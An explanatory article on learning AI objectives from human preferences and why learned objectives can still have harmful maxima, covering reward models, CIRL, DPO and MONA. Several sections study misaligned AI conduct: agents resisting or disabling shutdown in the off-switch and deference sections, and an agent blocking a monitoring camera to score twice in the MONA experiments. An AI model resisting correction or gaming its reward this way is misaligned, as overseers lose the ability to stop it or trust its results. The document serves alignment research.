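# Learning an AI system's objective from preferences, and the risk that remains at its maximum

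## Why a hand-written objective can have a maximum nobody foresaw

Preference learning means inferring what an AI system's objective should be from people's choices, comparisons, ratings or behaviour, instead of writing the objective down as a formula. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. One reason to use it is that the highest-scoring outcome under a hand-written objective may be one that its author never thought of and would hate. A learned objective has a highest-scoring outcome too, so anyone who builds one, or judges whether it is safe to optimise, needs to understand this weakness first.

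A policy is the set of probabilities with which a system chooses its actions or outputs. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The objective, U, is the utility function that the system maximises. True value, V, is how good an outcome is by the standard the designer cares about. Designers can write U as code, but nobody has a written version of V to check it against.

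Treating V as a single function is a simplification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that human values are incommensurable, meaning that two goods may have no common scale for trading one against the other. The examples below assume only that some outcomes are plainly far worse than others.

### The smile example

Suppose a designer wants people to be happy and sets U to the number of smiles in the world, because happy people smile. *Unforeseen maximum*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, points out that a powerful enough system could get a much higher count by converting all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already used a version of this example, in which an AI learns to make humans smile and ends up tiling the solar system with little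 faces.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, traces the example to a real proposal by Bill Hibbard. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a simple system to recognise positive emotion from faces, voices and body language, then build an intelligent system that acts to produce as much recognised emotion as it can. Soares expects such a system to mass-produce cheap animatronics that trigger the recogniser. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. Only half of this objective was hand-written, since the recogniser was to be learned from examples. The trouble Soares expects comes from maximising the recogniser's output.

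Arbital sets out the general pattern semi-formally. Write E[U | π] for the average U that one expects if the system follows policy π.

1. The designer thinks through a set of policies, N, and finds that π₁ has the highest E[U | π] among them. A system that maximises U will therefore, it seems, carry out π₁.
2. The designer also judges that π₁ is good by the standard that matters: E[V | π₁] is higher than E[V] would otherwise be.
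3. On the strength of these two judgements, the designer builds the system.
4. The system searches another set of policies, M. It contains π₁, but it also contains an attainable policy π₀ that the designer never considered, with E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁].
5. The system carries out π₀, which yields much less V than π₁ or does outright harm.

The designer can be right that making people happy is the best way to get smiles among the options they thought of (N), and right that it is good. The mistake is to infer that it is also the best way in M, the larger set the machine searches. Some of the surprises in M are good. Soares points out that a superintelligent machine would be useful because it could find plans its programmers never imagined, so confining the search to N would avoid the problem but give up much of the reason for building the system.

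Soares argues that unforeseen maxima will tend to be strange as well as new. Soares pictures the possible outcomes along three axes: how many human-shaped objects appear to show positive emotion, how large they are, and how much they matter morally. Nearly all human experience falls within one small region, where such objects are about two metres tall and have moral weight. Hibbard's objective contains only the count. The highest counts go with the smallest objects, and the smallest objects that can mimic emotion have little moral worth, so maximizing the count drives the other two variables to extremes. For objectives in general, Soares supports this only by analogy with a theorem of linear programming, that the maximum of a linear objective lies at a corner of the feasible region.

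Molecular smiley faces are a thought experiment, and Yudkowsky calls his own telling of the story a fable, not a forecast. Soares cites one actual observation. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. On an idealised model of the circuit board that included every feature people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced a standalone oscillator. On the physical board, it turned the printed tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The experiment shows steps 1 to 4 of the schema in a weak search with a modest aim. The harm in step 5 was only a useless circuit, so the experiment supports the claim that searches leave the designer's set N but is little evidence of how bad the results get.

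### Maximising compression

At the Singularity Summit in October 2009 Jürgen Schmidhuber, director of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, gave a talk on data compression as the principle behind curiosity, art, science and humour, which The New Atlantis' *Continuing coverage of the 2009 Singularity Summit* (2009) reported live. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the mathematics. An agent keeps a record of everything it has sensed and keeps looking for a shorter program that reproduces the record. Its curiosity reward is the number of bits that each improvement saves:

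r(t+1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h)

Here h is the whole record up to time t+1, p(t) and p(t+1) are the old and new compressors, both applied to h, and C is the length in bits of the compressed record. Newton's law of gravity would produce a large reward, because one short formula replaces many separate observations of falling apples.

Schmidhuber had considered easy ways to satisfy such a drive. An agent that sits in the dark receives perfectly predictable input, so it has nothing to improve. An agent that watches white noise receives input it can never compress. Neither agent gets any reward, so he argues that the drive leads an agent to seek regularities it does not yet know but can learn.

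Yudkowsky replied from the audience with an example that fits neither of those two cases. The agent could build a device that encrypts long streams of 1s and 0s and later reveals the key. Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. The stream looks like noise at first and takes about a million bits to store. After the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the stream with the key, a decryption routine and the instruction "a million zeros". If all that takes 10,000 bits, the reward is 990,000 bits. The device can then start again with a new key and a longer stream, whereas a physicist can discover gravity only once. In the schema, π₁ is "do art and science", the best policy that Schmidhuber considered, and π₀ is "build the device", which has higher U and almost no V.

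It is less clear how far this counts against Schmidhuber himself. Arbital reports that he proposed compression gain as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. In a 2016 talk at Stanford (transcribed as MIRI's *AI Alignment*), Yudkowsky recalled him offering it as the one true utility function. The live report from The New Atlantis covers bit rates, caricatures and music, but mentions neither a moral claim nor the exchange with Yudkowsky. In his paper, Schmidhuber adds the curiosity reward to an external reward for solving given tasks, and acknowledges that the paper ignores the possibility that curiosity does harm. The encrypted streams therefore refute compression as a complete objective, but he does not defend it as one in the paper. The example still illustrates the schema well, because anyone can check it with the formula without building the agent.

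### Why designers overlook such options

Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers several guesses about how a capable person could overlook π₀. One is that people mostly look for plans they would be willing to carry out, so someone with a stuck jar does not think of dynamite. An objection is that chess players do find the moves their opponents would like best. Arbital's answer is that taking another agent's perspective takes a deliberate step, which a designer with warm feelings towards the planned AI may skip, and that human brains have had practice imagining rivals but none imagining anything that would want molecular smiley faces. Another guess is that people tend not to search among plans that break the regularities of ordinary life, where problems seldom have molecular solutions.

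Another guess is that the designer's argument is incomplete. The designer may show that π₁ increases U without showing that nothing else increases U more, which the prediction requires. A reviewer can check a written proposal for that gap without having to explain why the author missed it.

Arbital labels all this psychologising, describes the historical cases as "alleged", and cites no experiments. The schema does not depend on the psychology, because a designer with no biases would still be unable to list M. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky attributed the difficulty to the search, saying that the AI covers a larger policy space than people can, "or even just a different policy space".

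### Why a penalty promotes a neighbouring option

The natural response to a bad π₀ is to forbid it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* works through an imaginary example. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. With more computing power, it finds that it could give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. A slightly smarter version plans to use cocaine. The programmers then penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and the AI plans to research a drug that is not on the list. When they ban it from forcibly giving anyone psychoactive drugs, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Eventually the AI becomes too capable for its programmers to edit, and it notices that it could alter human brains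 to produce their own opiates.

Heroin scored well because it causes the brain states that U counts. Anything else that causes those states scores nearly as well, and the penalty rules out only the outcomes that the programmers managed to describe. The highest remaining score therefore often belongs to an outcome just outside that description. Soares makes the same point about Hibbard's objective, noting that a ban blocks one way to reach a high count while the system goes on maximising the count. He adds that it is imprudent to build a system that searches for ways to bring about bad outcomes, even if one expects it to find none.

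Arbital limits this problem with patches to cases that meet three conditions. First, the system must select options by their consequences, or by some similar search, so that near neighbours of a blocked option share whatever made it attractive. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list those neighbours. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a programmer can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square is equivalent to it. Third, the programmers must lack an exact statement of what they want. Chess is rich, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't need an endless series of patches.

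Arbital cites as evidence people and firms that respond to a new law by doing the closest thing that is still legal. The pattern is familiar, though the article gives no data on how often it occurs. A researcher addressed as Paul, commenting below the article, accepts the argument but doubts its importance. He thinks a system that maximises X minus an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed", so reasonable researchers will work on other designs. The respondent says they disagree about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich space. Paul thinks some designs avoid this, but the respondent predicts that those designs will turn out to do it once someone specifies them fully. The question remains open for learned objectives, since many methods learn a score and then maximise it.

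### Why a short formula probably will not do

Starting with a carefully considered moral theory, instead of patching a crude objective such as smiles, may not solve the problem. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine giving theories that philosophers have proposed to an all-powerful genie that enforces them literally. Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one ecstatic experience. Told to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. Told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm call these cases intuition pumps. The cases depend on readers finding each result repugnant, and they cannot show that other theories would fail too.

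Arbital's *Complexity of value* argues for that more general conclusion in three parts. The first is that value contains many independent facts. It quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a just distribution of goods. Some of these appear to reduce to others, but the reduction fails under strong optimisation. Although a little more freedom often makes people a little happier, a powerful happiness maximiser would find more effective ways than freedom to produce happiness.

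The second part is that no clever principle will compress these facts. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no much shorter description. Arbital puts the share that compress to 990 bytes at under 1 in 1,024. That bound is very cautious, because ten bytes are 80 bits and counting the possible shorter descriptions gives a share of roughly 1 in 2⁸⁰. But the figure is for strings picked at random, so it applies to human values only if they resemble such strings. Many varied observations can follow from short laws, as in physics.

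The third part is fragility. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes right might realise none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it, for instance because the missing bytes encoded the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result.

In the LessWrong thread *How are the following for "new, intuitively compelling insights"?*, a commenter disputes that human values are a finely tuned accident of evolution, arguing that they are what one should expect from a simple learning process with a somewhat complex reward function. This could be true and still not help someone writing U by hand, because the learning process needs a lifetime of experience as input, and Arbital's thesis concerns an AI that gets no further data from humans. If anything, the comment gives a reason to learn the objective. The case against short formulas still rests on examples and plausibility, but none of the candidates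 above refutes its conclusion.

### From writing the objective to learning it

Soares takes a practical lesson from image recognition, where engineers can train a system to pick out cats in a video even though nobody can write a rule that does so. Similarly, people might label outcomes as better or worse and let a system infer the function behind the labels. If value involves too many facts for anyone to list, data can supply some that the designer would never have thought to write down.

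The people who made this argument did not present learning as a full solution. Arbital calls learning "only one ingredient to be combined with other methods", and warns that the maximum of a big, complicated learned function may also lie somewhere unforeseen, especially after the system becomes more capable. Soares calls value learning "but one component of a safe superintelligent system", alongside reasoning that people can inspect and a willingness to accept correction. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning a utility function for everything humans care about, says that success would not be enough for safety unless computing power and data were unlimited.

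Soares shows that the old maximum can return through the training data. The data might contain happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and animatronics satisfy that rule. To prevent this, the labellers would have had to foresee animatronics and include them with a low rating. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) adds that such a system could look well tested as long as making real people smile was the best plan it could find.

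In one respect, learning an objective makes its maximum harder for the designer to foresee. Yudkowsky could work out the maximum of Schmidhuber's objective from the audience because the objective fit in a sentence. A learned objective is usually a large neural network, and no one can find its maximum just by inspecting it.

### Terms for learned objectives

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the work into two parts. The first is learning a reward function from a user's feedback, and the second is training a policy to maximise it by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and making those that earn more reward more likely. The learned function is called the reward model. It is usually a neural network, and it serves as the utility function U by giving each output or outcome a score.

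The reference policy is the policy before anyone optimises it against the reward model. For a chatbot, it is the language model before that stage of training.

Best-of-n is the simplest way to optimise. The system draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference policy. As n grows, the draws are more likely to include rare outputs. Suppose the reference policy produces a particular output 1 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores it above all others. The chance that 100 draws include it is about 63 per cent, so best-of-100 will return it that often, whatever its true value.

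KL divergence measures how far the optimised policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. For each possible output y, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, then average over the outputs of the new policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time and the optimised policy gives one of them 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It is large when the optimised policy mostly gives outputs that the reference policy almost never gave.

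## Choosing what to learn: one utility function, many candidates, or a decision rule

A designer who wants a system to learn from people must still choose what it should learn. The system could learn one utility function, a set of candidate utility functions with a probability for each, or a decision rule, which maps situations to actions without needing a separate score. These options differ in what the designer still has to write by hand and in what the system then maximises.

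| What the system learns | What the designer still writes | What the system still maximises |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function | The kinds of function allowed, and a model of how people's choices reflect their values | The learned function |
| Many candidates with probabilities | The candidates, their starting probabilities and the same model of choice | The average of the candidates, weighted by probability |
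| A decision rule | Whose behaviour, comparisons or approval to learn from, and how | No separate score under pure imitation; an implicit or short-range score under some other methods |

### One utility function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that the person appears to be maximising. Reward modelling more often starts from people's comparisons of two outputs. Both have two steps, learning a score and then maximising it:

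Û = arg max over U of P(data | U)

π̂ = arg max over π of E[Û | π]

The first step picks the utility function that makes the observed data most probable. *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes the second step, in which the AI explicitly contains a utility function and maximises it, whether that function comes from data or from a designer.

Even so, the designer may write much of U. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a project in which researchers wrote a model of helicopter flight with a few free parameters, had a skilled pilot fly, and used IRL to fill in the parameters. A neural network has far more free parameters, so the designer writes much less of the function.

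The first step also needs P(data | U), which is a theory of how people with given values behave. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* writes as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here c is a choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two options is better by one unit, the person picks it half the time at β = 0, 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at β = 3. For comparisons of two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The formula allows for random mistakes, which become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. But people also make systematic errors, such as misjudging very high and very low probabilities. If someone buys every extended warranty because they overestimate the risk of a breakdown, a system that uses this formula will infer that they value warranties.

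### Many candidates, weighted by probability

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that never has to settle on one function. As LessWrong's *Value Learning* summarises the idea, the agent considers many possible sets of values and weighs each by its likelihood. Write e for everything that has happened so far and s for a complete stream of the agent's actions and observations, past and future. In simplified form, the agent chooses

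a* = arg max over a of Σₛ P(s | e, a) · Σ_U P(U | s) · U(s)

The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for one stream, weighting each candidate by its probability given the evidence in that stream. The outer sum averages the results over the streams that might follow from action a.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines CIRL, also known as the assistance game, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), but only the human knows the parameter θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it by watching what the human does. Because the robot's aim is always the human's reward, a robot that watches people fetch coffee learns to fetch it for them, whereas under plain IRL it might learn to seek coffee for itself.

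The game also gives the human a reason to teach. IRL usually assumes an expert who performs the task as well as possible, but this can be a poor way to teach. In a simulated navigation task, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond its location. Demonstrations designed to be informative visited both good areas and, over 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, gave the robot a better estimate of those parameters. An algorithm produced all of the demonstrations, so the result concerns what an ideal teacher would do. Designers still have reason to doubt the expert assumption, because experienced users may deliberately perform the task less well in order to teach.

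Once the robot acts alone and can learn nothing more, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its best policy maximises the average reward function under its current beliefs:

π_R = arg max over π of Σ_θ P(θ | h) · E[R_θ | π]

where h is what it has observed. In their example θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. After seeing the human make two staples, the robot believes that θ lies somewhere between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It can make 90 of one item or 50 of each, so it makes 90 staples, for an expected reward of 75 against 50 for the mixture. The average of several utility functions is itself a utility function and has a maximum of its own.

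Maximizing the average can still be safer than maximizing the most probable candidate. Suppose a risky option is worth 10 under one candidate and −100 under another, and a safe option is worth 5 under both. If the first candidate has a probability of 90 per cent, the risky option's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the agent chooses the safe option. At 99 per cent, the expected value is 8.9, and the agent chooses the risky option. It does so whenever the second candidate's probability is below 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent.

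Suppose also that the agent can propose the risky option to a person who knows which candidate is right and can make the agent take the safe option instead. The last column below gives the improvement the agent expects from asking.

| Probability of the bad candidate | Expected value of the risky option | Choice without asking | Expected gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | Safe | 4.5 |
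| 1% | 8.9 | Risky | 1.05 |
| 0.1% | 9.89 | Risky | 0.105 |
| 0 | 10 | Risky | 0 |

Uncertainty protects people only if the bad possibility is among the candidates and has enough weight. An agent can be unsure about many things and still fail to consider, or give too little weight to, the possibility that the one option that matters is bad. For instance, if every candidate gives a high score to the animatronics that Soares described, averaging the scores makes no difference. Ensembles, sets of separately trained reward models, can measure only the disagreement among their members.

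Computation limits how many candidates an agent can handle. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which works towards larger assistance games, notes that earlier studies used around ten or fewer discrete reward parameters, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game. Over time, their reward approaches 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the reward of the best joint policy in hindsight. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

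### Why deference may run out

The last column of the table is the reason that advocates of this approach expect an uncertain agent to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues let a robot act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human who may switch it off. Let U be the value of the action compared with being off. If the human always decides correctly, the robot's gain from waiting over its next best choice is

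Δ = min{ E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)] }

The first term is the good the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without permission. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, and it falls to zero as that uncertainty disappears.

If the human sometimes errs, the robot can stop asking while it is still uncertain. Suppose the person in the two-candidate example makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time. If the bad candidate has a probability of 1 per cent, asking has an expected value of about 9.65 and acting alone 8.9, so the robot asks. At 0.1 per cent, asking has an expected value of 9.74 and acting alone 9.89, so the robot acts alone. This can be the right behaviour. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not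 offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch if the human is imperfectly rational.

Private information weakens the case further. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, and the AI can have a reason to disable its off switch even when the human is rational. The paper adds that simple attempts to restore the incentive to defer may backfire.

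Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that even a very uncertain agent may resist correction. An agent might have three equally likely candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, which call for very different outcomes. When it begins to pursue U₁, its programmers walk towards the shutdown button, and it concludes that U₁ is wrong. It cannot tell which of the other two is right, but it believes that the programmers will act on the right one, so shutdown looks better than a compromise between U₂ and U₃.

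Arbital then adds another option, in which the agent avoids shutdown, studies people until it has learned all it can, and maximises whatever objective remains. A capable agent may expect this to do better than shutdown whichever candidate objective is true. The agent averages over any uncertainty that no evidence can resolve, so it ends up acting like one with a fixed utility function. If it can foresee this outcome, it has a reason to resist shutdown at the start.

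Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers and founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, debated this with Yudkowsky in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. Russell pointed out that "keep observing" is also an action people might object to. Under the off-switch result, the agent still does better to announce its plan and wait unless it is certain that they would allow it. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops looking for evidence once it expects to find nothing more of use, which can happen long before it is certain, and that it will protect itself in advance.

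Russell also argued that the agent could become sure of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He added that if the final objective were off by 0.1 per cent, people would still get 99.9 per cent of the attainable value, probably far more than they could achieve alone. But Russell defines the 0.1 per cent by the result of maximising, so his reply does not cover a function that agrees with V about almost every ordinary outcome and has a terrible maximum. Yudkowsky expects that kind of failure from any learning rule anyone now knows how to state.

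Astral Codex Ten doesn't pick a winner, but concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that it cannot correct. That seems right. If the true values are among the candidates and the evidence can identify them, it does little harm for the agent to stop deferring, because by then it is pursuing those values. But if the true values are missing, the agent will stop deferring even though people need to be able to stop it.

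*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of such a case. A robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ or a safe one worth 1, and θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and computes the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 for either value of θ, so nothing the human communicates about θ can make the faulty robot choose the safe action. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the remaining cases contribute at most 1.9 and the average is negative. An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot uses the faulty function to decide.

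Forcing the robot to obey a shutdown command raises the expected value to 0.9, but the loss returns if the robot can bypass the point where the human could give the command. Carey uses these small games as counterexamples and does not estimate how often real systems would contain such errors. He suggests making shutdown depend on one small module that people can verify, rather than on every part of the prior being right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats shutdown as a requirement in its own right. It attaches a shutdown instruction to each act in an assistance game and requires preferences over acts to be independent of preferences over shutdown, so that the robot neither blocks the switch nor triggers it.

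### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

A designer could include a huge range of candidates to avoid leaving out the true values, but human behaviour alone cannot decide among them. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that many combinations of values and errors predict exactly the same behaviour.

The Boltzmann formula, for example, depends on β and U only through their product, and β × U equals (−β) × (−U). Someone who chooses tea over coffee 95 per cent of the time may like tea better by one unit and choose fairly reliably, with β = 3. Or they may like coffee better by one unit and reliably choose what they like less, with β = −3. Both descriptions give the same probability to every choice, so more observations cannot separate them. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help much either, since a minus sign adds almost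 nothing to the length of a description. Another explanation that always fits is that the person makes no errors and values doing exactly what they did.

Nobody believes that people systematically pursue what they dislike, but the record of choices alone doesn't rule it out. The designer has to rule it out using other knowledge about people, here by requiring β to be positive. One suggestion is to learn people's biases along with their preferences, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that the system would still need some restriction on the errors people can make. An agent with many candidate utility functions has the same need, because it must know how probable an action is under each candidate before it can update.

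The assumed model of behaviour does not always have to be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a model of perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification, while Boltzmann rationality tolerates several kinds. But none of the standard models the paper examines tolerates even a slight mistake about how actions change the world or how heavily the person discounts later rewards. Under the Boltzmann model, the ambiguity left in the reward is low only if one evaluates the learned function in the environment that supplied the data, which a system that finds new options is likely to leave.

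### Learning a decision rule

An imitator does not need to separate values from errors, because it copies both. Given examples of what people did (a) in various situations (s), imitation learning chooses

π̂ = arg max over π of Σ log π(a | s)

In imitation learning, training maximises how closely the policy matches the examples. The finished policy does not compare outcomes, so there is no score on which molecular smiley faces could rank highest. The designer still chooses whom to copy and in which situations, and the examples provide little guidance for situations unlike them. A perfect imitator also does no better than the people it copies, so it will not produce plans that no person would have found.

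Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses people's comparisons and can therefore improve on the examples. It dispenses with the separate reward model, though not with the score. The usual two-stage method trains a policy to maximise

E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward model's score for output y and λ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. The policy that maximises this for a given prompt is

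π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(y) = λ · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + λ · log Z

Any policy therefore has an implicit score, which is high for outputs it produces more often than the reference policy does. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy until the implicit scores predict people's comparisons. The term with Z is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels.

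Fitting the implicit score can require large changes in the model's probabilities. If nine people in ten prefer answer A to answer B and λ is 0.1, DPO has to raise the probability of A relative to B by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The comparison constrains only this ratio, so training can make both answers less likely, and the lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared.

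Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. They used DPO and two related methods to train language models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference policy in KL divergence, quality rose and then fell, much as it does with a separate reward model. The decline often began before the end of the first pass through the training data. GPT-4's judgement is only a proxy for true value, but the experiment is enough to show that removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimisation.

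Another way to learn a rule is to have an overseer approve single steps. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains a system to maximise

J = E[ Σ γᵏ · Approval(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ) ], for k from 0 to h − 1

where γ discounts later steps and h is the number of steps that count. With h = 1, the system gains nothing in training from a step that only sets up a later trick. The overseer looks further ahead than the system, so the system can still learn steps that pay off later, provided that the overseer understands why they are good.

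*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined one of MONA's original test environments. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid should complete a task with boxes while a camera watches, but it can block the camera and score twice. In the original data, ordinary reinforcement learning cheated this way 91.5 per cent of the time. MONA with exact approval never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time. Exact approval is possible in such a small grid because a program can calculate the consequences of every move. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. One classifier predicted intended behaviour, another predicted cheating, and the reward was the difference between their predictions.

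In the best run with learned approval, the agent showed no cheating but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. More training might restore the intended behaviour or bring the cheating back. Even with longer training, the experiment would not test a trick that nobody foresaw, because someone had to identify blocking the camera as cheating before the second classifier could learn to predict it.

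In MONA, the designer chooses h and decides how the overseer forms its approval. Heath reports the original paper's conjecture that safety declines as approval depends more on the results achieved, until MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again. An overseer who approves only steps they understand offers more protection, but will also reject good steps they do not understand.

### Whether preferences are the right target

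All of these methods except imitation and some forms of approval treat people's preferences as the learning target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes this. People often have no settled preference between two options and construct one from reasons and values when a question comes up, so their answers change with time and context. The paper concludes that reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people will trade one good against another on a common scale, and that in other settings an AI should follow standards that fit its social role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate those standards.

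In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley reaches a similar position from ethics. Ethicists have proved impossibility theorems about agents pursuing several objectives that can't be reduced to one another, and Eckersley uses these theorems to argue against giving an advanced AI a utility function.

*Full toy model for preference learning* shows what can happen when someone builds a single utility function anyway. An imaginary robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. It has preferences about where an egg sits on the conveyor belt, but none between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. To put everything on one scale, the procedure gives the belt outcomes and the floor outcomes the same average value. Some belt positions then get a positive value, though intuitively none should. The author calls the numbers odd and uses the robot's preferences about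 its own preferences to override them. Where people have no preference, the designer's default supplies one, and a system that maximises the resulting function will act on that default as readily as on the preferences people expressed.

One reply is that this counts against simple utility functions but not against learning from people. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values give rise to others, so a system could infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, if it knew that someone cares about their health, it could predict their view of a treatment they have never had to choose. If this works, it would help with options the data doesn't cover. But the designer would have to make a further assumption about how people reason from one value to another, and that assumption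 would have to be correct.

Another reply is that role-based standards are also hard to learn. People disagree about what a good assistant would do, and a system has to learn the answer from their judgements, which contain errors too. If it then maximises a learned score for being a good assistant, the highest-scoring behaviour may be something that nobody would call assistance. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests building, instead of such a maximiser, tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but do not add up to one utility function over everything. How much safer these systems would be depends on how hard they still search within each task.

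## Fitting a utility function to comparisons, and why accuracy does not settle its maximum

Whatever a designer decides to learn from people, the designer usually asks them many times which of two outputs is better and fits a score to the answers. The designer can then check the score on new comparisons by counting how often it ranks the preferred output higher. A score can do very well on this check and still give its highest value to a bad output.

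### Collecting the comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure for language models. Models produce two answers to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and the designer stores the prompt with the chosen and the rejected answer. People can often make this choice even when they could not write the ideal answer themselves.

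In one of their examples, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources, because political positions change. The person preferred the second answer, which was more accurate, but also longer and more cautious. A score that rewarded only length would explain this choice as well as one that rewarded accuracy. Distinguishing the two explanations requires other comparisons, in which the shorter answer is the accurate one.

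The labels can come from sources other than ordinary users. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparison. A task verifier is a program that checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. Both make labels cheaper, but a score fitted to another model's judgements will also reproduce that model's mistakes.

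Designers also choose the source of the rejected answers, which can be the current policy, an earlier version of it, human writers, or a system built to produce bad answers. Zhao points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the learned score may capture format and refusals but little about subtle truthfulness. If the two answers are very similar, labels become noisy and expensive.

### Fitting the scores

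With the reliability parameter β set to 1, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Solving for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the share of people who prefer A. If A wins 73 per cent of the time, the gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If it wins 88 per cent of the time, the gap is about 2. An even split means a gap of zero.

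With many outputs and few comparisons of each, the designer fits all the scores together by maximum likelihood, choosing the function that makes the recorded choices most probable:

r̂ = arg max over r of Σ ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

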